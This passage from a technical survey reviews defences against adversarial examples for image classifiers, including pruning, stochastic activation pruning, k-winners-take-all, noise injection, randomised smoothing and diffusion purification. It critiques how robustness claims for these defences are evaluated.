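| 6% | 90.2% | 41.7% |

Masking two or three features raised accuracy under FGSM by almost ten percentage points, and masking more than 2% of the features brought no further gain. The effect was much smaller on other networks. Masking 10% of the features added about four points for a wide ResNet and three for a VGG network, an older convolutional design.

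These gains are weak evidence of robustness. Gao and colleagues appear to have made one set of adversarial examples and tested every version of the network on it. If so, the masked versions faced only a transfer attack from the unmasked one. FGSM is also too weak to test robustness, since it left the undefended network with 29.6% accuracy. The mask multiplies each feature by 0 or 1, so an attacker could run PGD directly on the masked network. The experiment does show that a few features accounted for much of the effect of one particular perturbation.

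### Adversarial Neural Pruning

A better method would choose the mask while the attacker adapts to it. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, built this into adversarial training. They define the vulnerability of feature k as its average change under attack:

$$v_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|z_k(x) - z_k(x')|\,\big]$$

Here z_k is the feature's value, x is the original image and x′ is the attacked one. For each batch, training does three things:

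1. It runs PGD on the network with the current mask in place.
2. It updates the weights to lower the classification loss, plus a penalty on the network's average vulnerability.
3. It updates the mask to lower the loss on the attacked images, with a second term that favours dropping features.

A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so the method learns a probability π_k of keeping each feature and draws a nearly binary value:

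$$m_k = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\Big[\log\tfrac{\pi_k}{1-\pi_k} + \log\tfrac{u}{1-u}\Big]\Big)$$

The random number u lies between 0 and 1. A small τ pushes m_k close to 0 or 1 but still lets the gradient reach π_k.

The results below are for a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, under 40-step PGD with random restarts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
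|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary, with a learned mask | 92.9% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.5% | 49.9% |
| Adversarial, with the vulnerability penalty | 87.4% | 51.5% |
| Adversarial, with the learned mask | 88.4% | 55.6% |
| Adversarial, with both | 88.2% | 56.2% |

Pruning alone gave almost no protection. Combined with adversarial training, it added nearly six points of robust accuracy and slightly improved clean accuracy. The full method removed 77% of the network's units and more than halved the computation. Choosing the pruning mask before starting adversarial training worked much less well. Removing more than about 80% of the units reduced both clean and robust accuracy.

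However, the attack in these tests looks too weak. PGD normally reduces an undefended CIFAR-10 network to about zero accuracy at this budget, but here the undefended network kept 13.8%. Its accuracy was still 11.8% after 100 steps and 13.7% after 500, so the attack was getting stuck, perhaps because the cross-entropy gradient had vanished. The pruned network's accuracy stayed at 56.2% up to 1,000 steps, but this is less reassuring when the same attack can't break an undefended network. Madaan and colleagues also offer a smooth loss surface as evidence against gradient masking, but AutoAttack would be a stronger check.

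Some of the six points could also come from less overfitting. Rice and colleagues gained eight points just by stopping adversarial training at the right time, and a network with fewer active features may overfit less. A fair comparison would use each network's best checkpoint.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, randomly drop activations, the numbers that neurons output for a particular image, each time the network makes a prediction. Their argument comes from game theory. When two players have opposed interests, the best strategy is often random, because the opponent then can't prepare for a single move.

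Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) prefers to keep large activations. For a layer with activations h, it gives activation j the probability

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

and draws r times, putting each choice back before the next draw. It sets every activation that never came up to zero. The others it scales up to compensate:

$$h_j \;\to\; \frac{h_j}{1-(1-p_j)^r}$$

The denominator is the probability that activation j comes up at least once. With four activations and four draws, the numbers might be:

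| Activation | Probability per draw | Chance of surviving | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 94% | 5.3 |
| 3 | 30% | 76% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 10% | 34% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 10% | 34% | 2.9 |

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) preserves each activation's value on average, so it works on a trained network without retraining, but this also weakens the defence. If the network were linear, the pruned network's average output and gradient would match those of the unpruned network, so an attacker who averaged over enough random prunings would be attacking the original, undefended model.

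Dhillon and colleagues applied SAP to a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, with as many draws as each layer has activations. They attacked it with small gradient steps of one unit on the 0–255 scale, averaging ten draws at each step:

| Budget | Unpruned network | SAP, attacked directly | SAP, attacked with examples made on the unpruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1/255 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
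| 2/255 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4/255 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

At 4/255, the transfer attack lowered accuracy by 26 points more than the direct attack, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the difference and attributed it to the noise and computation involved in attacking SAP. This explanation accounts for the weakness of their direct attack but gives no reason to believe the 76.7% figure. The direct attack also used only four steps at this budget.

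Athalye and colleagues broke SAP with EOT. They also averaged ten draws at each step, but they ran PGD to convergence and fixed a numerical fault in which SAP sometimes divides by numbers very close to zero, making its gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 (almost 4/255) and to 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong all ten times out of ten, accuracy at 0.031 was below 10%.

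Dhillon and colleagues tried several methods similar to SAP, including ordinary dropout, which drops every activation with the same probability, and random removal of weights. None of these made the network robust, and Dhillon and colleagues couldn't say why SAP was different. The numerical fault may also explain this difference, because dropout scales the surviving activations by one fixed number and so has no near-zero divisors to spoil the gradient.

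They also reported that SAP raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network by nearly eight points at 16/255 and 32/255. That test used a one-step attack, so it doesn't show that the two defences work well together.

### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to destroy the gradient on purpose. Most networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a function that keeps only the k largest values in the whole layer:

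$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The designer sets a sparsity ratio γ, and k is γ times the layer's size. With a γ of 0.1, the layer keeps one value in ten.

The function is deterministic but discontinuous. If a layer has the values 3.00, 2.00, 1.99 and 0.50 and k is 2, the function keeps the two largest and outputs 3.00, 2.00, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value by 0.02, the output becomes 3.00, 0, 2.01 and 0. The next layer then receives a very different input, which may change which values it keeps. Xiao and colleagues proved that in wide layers even a small change to the input is likely to change which values are kept. A gradient is correct only until the next such change, so it is of little use to an attacker.

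Training still works because each update to the weights changes the winners for only a small share of the images. It slows when γ is 0.2 or less, so the designers start with a larger γ and lower it gradually, training for two epochs at each value.

They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 0.031. Robust accuracy is the lowest figure from any of their attacks:

| Training | ReLU, clean | ReLU, robust | k-winners, clean | k-winners, robust |
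|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.6% | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 49.8% | 76.6% | 55.0% |

Xiao and colleagues knew about BPDA but argued that no smooth function could replace theirs, because the errors would build up from layer to layer. They also tested transfer attacks, which left the adversarially trained network with 73.4% accuracy. Since this was higher than its accuracy under white-box attacks, they saw no sign of gradient masking.

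The transfer test couldn't have found the problem. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also calls the transfer test weak, and considers a stronger attacker who has the training data and can query the network. Two of the other attacks were designed to minimise l2 distance instead of the l-infinity distance used for scoring, and the gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps and were not repeated.

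Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps of PGD. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the loss around an image, it stayed flat for a short distance and then jumped to a new level, even for perturbations of less than 0.1%. The gradient described only one small plateau, so it did not give the attacker the slope of the whole neighbourhood.

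They therefore averaged over the plateaus, estimating the slope at each of 100 steps from 20,000 normally distributed random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255. This required two million evaluations of the network per image. The attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0% and the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.16%, from the 50.0% they quote for it.

Adversarial training with ReLU had kept 43.6% accuracy under attack in the designers' own tests, so the new activation function removed nearly all of that training's benefit. The attack used in training was too weak, as it was with thermometer encoding.

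AutoAttack would have exposed most of this failure, but it still left a k-winners network with 18.5% accuracy. Designers of methods that switch activations on and off should assume that even a low accuracy under AutoAttack is an overestimate until they have confirmed the figure with an attack that averages over a neighbourhood.

Despite its name, feature squeezing applies a related idea to the image's pixels, for example by reducing the number of colour levels so that rounding removes small changes. With eight levels, neighbouring levels are about 36 units apart. If pixel values are evenly spread, an attacker with a budget of 8 can push a value over the next rounding threshold in a chosen direction about 22% of the time. Each successful push moves the value by about 36 units, so the average effect is still 8. BPDA defeats colour reduction, and Athalye and colleagues add that combining several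 defences of this kind is usually not much stronger than using the best one alone.

### Modules for adversarially trained networks

More recent designers start with adversarial training and add a small module that adjusts the network's features. The adjustments are usually gentler than pruning and vary from image to image:

- Feature denoising, from 2019, smooths each feature using similar features elsewhere in the image, then passes the result through a small convolution.
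- Channel suppression turns down channels (groups of features that one filter produces) that seem to respond to perturbations. CAS and CIFS, both from 2021, work this way.
- Feature recalibration, as in FSR from 2023, separates robust from non-robust features and tries to recover useful information from the second group instead of discarding it.

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, compared several such modules with their own, called A3. For each image, A3 computes a nearly binary mask m over the channels. It then measures the total size of all the activations, s₁, and the total size within the masked channels, s₂, and rescales each channel z_c:

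$$f = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}, \qquad z_c \to \begin{cases}(1-f)\,z_c & \text{if } m_c = 1\\ f\,z_c & \text{if } m_c = 0\end{cases}$$

If s₁ is 1,000 and the masked channels account for half of it, f is about 0.90. The masked channels then keep about 10% of their strength and the others keep about 90%, which is close to pruning.

During training, A3 also makes an amplified copy of the features by reversing the sign of the adjustment. One extra loss term penalises the network if the attenuated features give a higher loss on an attacked image than the amplified features. Another pulls the attenuated outputs for the clean and attacked images together and pushes the amplified ones away. The network uses only the attenuated features for its final prediction.

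The table gives results for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. FPCM adjusts high and low frequencies in the features, and EMFF combines features from several layers according to how uncertain they are.

| Module | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| CAS | 82.5% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| CIFS | 80.6% | 51.3% | 43.7% |
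| FSR | 82.8% | 51.5% | 45.9% |
| EMFF | 81.8% | 51.0% | 45.8% |
| FPCM | 85.5% | 49.9% | 46.1% |
| A3 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% |

Channel suppression raised accuracy under PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues tested the channel suppression modules CAS and CIFS with two networks, three datasets and three kinds of adversarial training. In all 18 combinations, both modules gave lower accuracy under AutoAttack than using no module. Suppressing channels seems to have interfered with PGD more than it made the network robust.

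A3 improved the AutoAttack score in all 18 combinations, by 0.9 to 4.3 points. It was the best module in 16 of them, and EMFF beat it in the other two. A3 adds about 2% to the ResNet-18's weights and much less than 1% to its computation.

But the test in which Gonçalves and colleagues switched the module off after training gives reason for caution:

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
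|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 85.1% | 51.6% | 46.7% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% |

Most of the 3-point gain under AutoAttack comes from how A3 trains the network, and switching the module on adds only 0.56 points. Under PGD, the module accounts for 7 points of the 9.5-point gain. Because the module helps far more against PGD than against AutoAttack, it is probably masking some gradients, even though every step in A3 has a derivative. A designer could therefore keep the training method and leave out the module, losing only about half a point under AutoAttack.

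None of the attacks in this comparison was designed for a particular module. One obvious adaptive attack would make adversarial examples with A3 switched off and run them on the full network, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax. A3's mask formula also includes random noise, so if the noise is left on at prediction, the attack should average over it. Until someone runs such tests, 47.3% is best read as a weakly tested upper bound. The comparison didn't include feature denoising.

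### Removing weights

Designers prune weights for a different reason, mainly to fit a network into limited memory. "Adversarial pruning" methods try to do this without losing robustness. Most train a robust network, choose which weights to remove, and then train the remaining weights a little more.

The simplest rule removes the smallest weights. HYDRA, from 2020, instead learns how much each weight matters for robustness. It gives every weight a score s and solves

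$$\min_s\; \hat L\big(w \odot M(s,k)\big)$$

where L̂ is the loss on attacked images, w is the list of weights and M is a mask that keeps the k weights with the highest scores. The weights stay fixed at this stage, and only the scores change. The mask has no useful derivative, so HYDRA ignores it when computing gradients, much as an attacker using BPDA would. HARP, from 2023, adds terms that let it learn how much to remove from each layer.

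A small change in the scores can swap many weights in and out of the mask. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is designed to make the choice of weights more stable. At each update, it shifts the scores slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the update at that point, and then removes the shift. This favours scores that still give a low loss after small changes. S2AP can be added to HYDRA or HARP.

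These are AutoAttack accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, trained with TRADES:

| Weights removed | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP | HARP | HARP with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47.6% | 48.3% | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| 90% | 46.8% | 47.3% | 49.5% | 50.3% |
| 95% | 43.0% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 49.5% |
| 99% | 36.1% | 37.2% | 42.2% | 43.0% |

HARP's advantage over HYDRA grows from about one point to six as the network shrinks, so the position of the remaining weights seems to matter more when there are few of them. S2AP gave a higher score in 43 of 48 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house numbers, but its gains on CIFAR-10 never exceeded 1.3 points. Piras and colleagues also chose S2AP's main setting by robust accuracy, which may favour it slightly.

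S2AP also adds adversarial weight perturbation to the final training stage, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of its better mask. Before that stage, when only the masks differed, a VGG-16 with 99% of its weights removed scored 24.2% with HARP's mask and 36.4% with the S2AP version. After further training, the scores were 41.4% and 42.0%, so training the surviving weights made up most of the difference.

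Pruning lowers accuracy more on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 pruned with HARP had a robust accuracy of 33.0% with 80% of its weights removed, 24.1% with 90% removed and 12.9% with 99% removed. Clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 28.7% over the same range.

### Added or preserved robustness

Early results conflicted on whether sparse networks are more robust. Madaan and colleagues cite two 2018 studies that found a benefit from moderate sparsity and a third that found the opposite. Later evidence suggests that removing weights preserves robustness at best. Dhillon and colleagues removed the smallest weights from an undefended network and found that it was no harder to attack, because the perturbation passed through the remaining weights. When Madaan and colleagues removed 75% of the weights during adversarial training, robust accuracy was 47.4%, compared with 49.9% without pruning.

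The ResNet-18 results fit this pattern. Gonçalves and colleagues' unpruned ResNet-18 scored 47.0% under AutoAttack after TRADES training, slightly less than HARP's 48.9% with 80% of the weights removed. But the pruned network had a second round of training and the two studies used different settings, so the two-point difference isn't evidence that pruning itself helped. The comparison does show that pruning can remove most of the weights in a network of this size without greatly reducing its accuracy under attack.

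Pruning can still be better than training a small network from the start. With 99% of its weights removed, the ResNet-18 has about 112,000 left, and at that size HARP kept 80.7% clean accuracy and 42.2% robust accuracy. The single ResNet-20 in Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests has more than twice as many weights and reached 73.2% clean and 42.0% robust accuracy, though under a different attack. Removing scattered weights mainly saves storage. Madaan and colleagues note that it doesn't make a network faster in practice, whereas removing whole features or filters does.

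A designer might use the saved memory for an ensemble, since ten networks with 90% of their weights removed have about as many weights in total as one full network. But pruned copies of the same network may share its weaknesses. SAP is an extreme case because it draws a differently pruned copy for every prediction. On more than 90% of images, a single perturbation still fooled all ten draws. The ensemble's members should therefore start from separately trained networks.

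## Adding random noise in training and at prediction

Stochastic activation pruning relies on chance to make a network hard to attack. Many other defences do the same by adding random noise to the image or to the network's internal values. Designers use noise because it takes little computation and doesn't depend on any particular attack. They may add it only in training, keep it during prediction, or follow it with a denoiser, a second model meant to remove both the noise and the attacker's perturbation.

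### Random noise compared with an attack

For the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, random changes of 8/255 shift the score by about 0.017 (one standard deviation), while an attacker shifts it by 0.96. The random total is so small because it grows only with the square root of the number of pixel values:

$$\tfrac{8}{255}\times 0.01\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.017$$

Trying more random perturbations hardly helps. The best of a million would typically shift the score by about 0.085, and the chance that a single one shifts it by 0.5 is less than one in 10¹⁸⁰. Gaussian (normally distributed) noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the full pixel range, ruins the picture but typically shifts the score by only 0.28, less than the attack does.

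Deep networks are also less sensitive to random noise than to adversarial perturbations. In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that moving images in random directions barely changed the network's logits and loss, while moving the same images towards an adversarial example clearly raised the logit of the wrong class.

Training on noise also puts pressure on the wrong property of the weights. For a linear classifier with weights w, noise of standard deviation σ and an l-infinity attack of size ε have these effects:

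$$\text{typical shift from noise} = \sigma\,\|w\|_2, \qquad \text{largest shift from an attack} = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

Two classifiers can respond identically to noise and very differently to an attacker. Here both σ and ε are 8/255:

| Weights | Typical shift from noise | Largest shift from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 weights of size 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.96 |
| One weight of size 0.55, the rest zero | 0.017 | 0.017 |

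Noise gives training no reason to prefer the second classifier, although an attacker can move its score 55 times less.

### Gaussian augmentation

The simplest method adds fresh Gaussian noise to each training image and keeps the true label. The trained network is deterministic, so an attacker can run ordinary PGD on it. Training takes about as much computation as usual and far less than adversarial training.

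A 2017 defence combined Gaussian augmentation with a modified ReLU activation. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021), this made the network somewhat more stable, but other researchers found that the defence wasn't robust to PGD or to the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. Gaussian augmentation is still useful for randomised smoothing, which needs a classifier that is accurate on noisy images.

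### Random resizing and rotation

If the noise stays on at prediction, the attacker can't know exactly which computation an image will go through. Athalye and colleagues still cut the random-resizing defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0% with expectation over transformation (EOT). The defence's designers had tested it with an attack that overfitted to a few fixed sizes and positions, and even the 32.8% counted only images that the model had originally classified correctly.

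EOT wasn't even necessary. In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated earlier attacks on randomised defences with one draw per step instead of many, adjusting only the number and size of the steps:

| Defence | Gradients per image with EOT | Success | Gradients per image without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
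| Other random image transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| A detector that adds noise to the image | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Each small step of PGD uses a new random draw, so a long run averages over the randomness even with one draw per step. Rotating an image by a random angle between -90 and 90 degrees protected it no better. With 50 gradients per image at 8/255, the attack always succeeded, whether it took 50 steps with one draw each or 10 steps with five draws each.

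These defences were not random enough to stop ordinary PGD. Later designers added more randomness. BaRT, for example, chooses among 25 kinds of transformation and randomises the settings of each. Breaking it took three years and a complicated adaptive attack. EOT helps against defences with this much randomness, so a tester should still use it. Changing the type of preprocessing hasn't helped much either. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), adaptive attacks defeated three randomised preprocessing defences, including a version of feature squeezing with added noise.

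### Noise inside the network

Random Self-Ensemble (RSE), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer, both in training and at prediction. It averages the predictions over several noise draws, so one set of weights acts as an ensemble. Liu and colleagues reported 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the C&W attack, compared with less than 10% for an undefended network. That attack minimises l2 distance, so the result is weak evidence about l-infinity robustness at 8/255.

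Wang and colleagues tested this kind of noise on a small CIFAR-10 network that scored 79.2% without it. With RSE's recommended noise levels, clean accuracy fell to about 60%, so they used noise ten times weaker, which kept clean accuracy at 78.0%. PGD then succeeded on 100% of images at 8/255, even in targeted attacks. This result rules out weak noise as a defence but doesn't directly test RSE at full strength.

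They also attacked the network with its noise switched off and tested the resulting images on the noisy version. This worked about as well as EOT with ten draws and needed a tenth as many gradients. The noise varies around one fixed network, so an attacker can target that network and ignore the noise. Wang and colleagues' own defence instead switches at random between separately trained blocks, much like a randomised ensemble.

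Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), which He, Rakin and Fan introduced in 2018, lets the network learn how much noise to use. For a layer's weights v, it computes

$$\tilde v = v + \alpha\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2)$$

where s is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and α is a number that training adjusts. The same formula works for activations. Noise usually raises the loss on clean images, so ordinary training would push α towards zero. PNI therefore includes adversarial examples in training. On a ResNet-20, He and colleagues reported about seven points more accuracy under PGD than with adversarial training alone, and one point more on clean images.

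Adversarial training already accounts for most of this network's robustness, so a tester should check whether the noise adds the extra seven points. This means averaging gradients over enough noise draws and also crafting adversarial examples with α set to zero, which removes the noise. If those examples fool the noisy network, the gain came from noise disrupting the original attack. The same check applies to Adv-BNN, which combines adversarial training with random weights. The Adv-BNN paper reports large gains over both RSE and adversarial training.

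Noise can look much more effective against an attacker who knows only one version of the model. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a trained network's weights and reported accuracy gains of up to 74.2%. In their tests, the attacker computed adversarial examples on one network, and a different noisy copy then classified them. The gains were largest when the attacker made the smallest possible changes. Such images lie just across the boundary between two classes, so a slight movement of the boundary can restore the right answer. An attacker with a fixed budget of 8/255 can keep changing the image within that budget until it fools most noisy copies.

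### Why the protection fades

Noise lowers clean accuracy, so designers usually train the model on noisy images to recover it. Gao and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that recovering the accuracy this way removes the protection. In their example, the input is a single number x, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 around +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The undefended classifier uses the sign of x to predict the class. The defence adds noise θ with mean 1 and standard deviation σ.

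The table works out their formulas for a σ of 1 and an attacker who can move x by 0.5. Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correct answers that survive an attack. The last column gives the usual measure, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
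| Noise added, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, boundary moved to suit it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority answer over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

As the classifier adapts to the noise, its clean accuracy recovers and the survival rate returns to its starting value. A classifier that gives the same answer whatever the noise is no harder to attack than the original model. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern in image networks, where fine-tuning on the defence's transformations lowered robustness.

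The last column shows that the noise never raises accuracy under attack in this example. A larger share of correct answers survives the attack, but the noise leaves fewer correct answers to start with. A paper that tests a noisy defence only on images the defence classified correctly before the attack can therefore report a gain even when accuracy under attack has not improved.

The example is linear. A majority vote can do more for a deep network because its class boundaries curve, so averaging over noise produces a different, smoother classifier. This benefit comes from the averaging, not from the attacker's uncertainty about the next draw. Tramèr and colleagues similarly concluded from the defences they broke that adding randomness rarely helps unless the defence has a principled reason to use it.

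### Scoring a randomised model

A randomised model may classify the same attacked image correctly once and wrongly the next time, so its robust accuracy depends on how the tester counts. The table shows three ways of scoring one image, assuming that all the wrong answers name the same class:

| Chance of an error in one draw | One answer is right | Ten answers in a row are right | Majority of 11 is right |
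|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | more than 99.9% |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 92% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 25% |

The single-answer score is relevant if an attacker gets one try, and the ten-answer score if the attacker can resubmit an image and needs only one success. A majority vote makes errors less likely on images that the model usually gets right, but more likely on images that it usually gets wrong.

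Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that scoring a single draw underestimates the risk from resubmission. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, use the same stricter measure, worst-case robust accuracy:

$$1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\;\max_{i\le N} A_i^{(j)}$$

S is the number of test images, N is the number of draws, and A is 1 if draw i misclassifies image j and 0 otherwise. An image counts as broken if at least one of its N draws misclassifies it. Testers usually set N to 10 because they assume that a system such as a login page would block the attacker after 10 attempts. Kassis and colleagues point out that someone sending spam or phishing messages can usually retry without limit.

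Ten draws also miss rare errors. Talluri proposes at least 50. If the model misclassifies an image on 2% of draws, 50 draws still have a 36% chance of missing the error, and it takes about 150 to reduce that chance to 5%.

The following order makes the test easier to trust:

1. Fix the random numbers and attack the resulting deterministic model. Carlini and colleagues advise this because an attack that fails here is probably faulty.
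2. Restore the randomness a little at a time, and check that the attack's success falls gradually.
3. Increase the number of draws per gradient until more draws stop helping.
4. Choose the best perturbation using one set of draws, then measure its success on new ones. Otherwise, a lucky draw can make a poor perturbation look good.
5. Report accuracy for one answer and for a stated number of attempts. If the deployed model uses a majority vote, attack and score the vote.

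A vote over many noisy predictions hardly changes between attempts, so an attacker gains almost nothing by retrying, but it multiplies the computation for every prediction. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible, because it can help an attacker who keeps trying and is often unnecessary for robustness. A deterministic version of a defence is also much easier to test.

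### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses noise to prove robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published its standard guarantee in 2019. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that an ordinary classifier f chooses most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big]$$

Suppose f chooses the top class with probability p. Moving the image by an l2 distance R moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by R. The two clouds overlap heavily if R is small compared with σ, so the top class can't lose much probability. In the worst case, its probability falls from p to

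$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The top class keeps its majority until this value falls to one half, which gives the certified radius:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. No l2 perturbation smaller than this can change the answer, whatever the attacker knows.

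The l-infinity guarantee is much smaller. If all d pixel values change by ε, the l2 distance is ε√d, so the proof covers an l-infinity budget of only

$$\varepsilon = \frac{R}{\sqrt d} = \frac{1.16}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.021$$

This is about 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10, below the usual 8/255. A better proof can't close the gap for every classifier, because for a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size, the worst l-infinity perturbation points in the same direction as the worst l2 perturbation, which the l2 proof already accounts for.

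The designer also has to estimate p by sampling. If all the draws agree and the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, a thousand draws with a σ of 0.5 certify at most about 5.7/255. Reaching 8/255 takes about 27,000 draws per image, which Kassis and colleagues consider impractical.

The problem grows with image size. The table uses a top-class probability of 0.99 throughout:

| Images | Pixel values | l-infinity guarantee with noise of 0.5 | Noise needed to guarantee 8/255 |
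|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10.6/255 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 5.3/255 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.76/255 | 5.2 |

On ImageNet, the noise would have to be 5.2 times the full range from black to white. Averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels would cut it to 0.75 times that range, but would also shrink the picture to 32 × 32, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. The classifier would then have to recognise ImageNet's many classes from these small, noisy pictures.

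Two results from 2020 show that other kinds of noise don't avoid the difficulty. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of distributions with independent noise in each pixel value, the largest lp radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as

$$\frac{1}{d^{\,1/2 - 1/p}} \qquad (p > 2)$$

up to a constant factor. For l-infinity, 1/p is zero, so the radius shrinks with the square root of d, as in the table. Blum and colleagues allowed any noise distribution that works for every base classifier. They proved that the noise in almost every pixel value must grow with the square root of d to maintain a fixed l-infinity guarantee, so in large enough images it eventually swamps the content. Neither result rules out empirical robustness, or a proof that uses particular properties of one network.

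### Diffusion purification

One way to make a classifier work on noisy images is to denoise them first. Diffusion models are good at this because they remove noise in many small steps. Diffusion purification, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022 as DiffPure, uses one as follows:

1. Add a chosen amount of Gaussian noise to the image, hoping to drown the perturbation.
2. Run the diffusion model from that noise level to produce a clean image.
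3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

In DiffPure's kind of diffusion model, the noisy image is

$$x_{t} = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\eta, \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

and α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much can turn a cat into a dog. The method doesn't need a new classifier, and nothing in it is specific to one norm.

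PixelDefend, an older defence with a similar aim, used a different generative model to replace an image with a more probable one nearby. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity bound of 0.031 and considered the full system too hard to differentiate. Athalye and colleagues approximated its gradient with BPDA and cut accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

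Diffusion purification has scored much higher, but the scores depend heavily on the attack. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, collected the following results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The third row is their own method, from January 2026:

| Defence | Clean | BPDA with EOT | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 81.5% | 63.1% | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim's version, eight rounds of purification | 90.2% | 82.3% (one round) | 70.5% | 55.8% |
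| NADD | 90.2% | 85.2% | 71.1% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial training with generated images | 87.5% | not reported | 63.4% | 66.0% |

DiffPure's robust accuracy is 81% or 47%, depending on the attack. BPDA is the weakest attack because it replaces the purifier's gradient with an approximation. AutoAttack is stronger than PGD against the adversarially trained network but weaker against all three purifiers. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why AutoAttack is less effective against purifiers: gradients vanish or explode over the many denoising steps, storing them all takes too much memory, and the process involves a lot of randomness. If each defence is scored by its lower accuracy under AutoAttack and PGD, the adversarially trained network is about four points ahead of NADD.

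### Attacks with correct gradients

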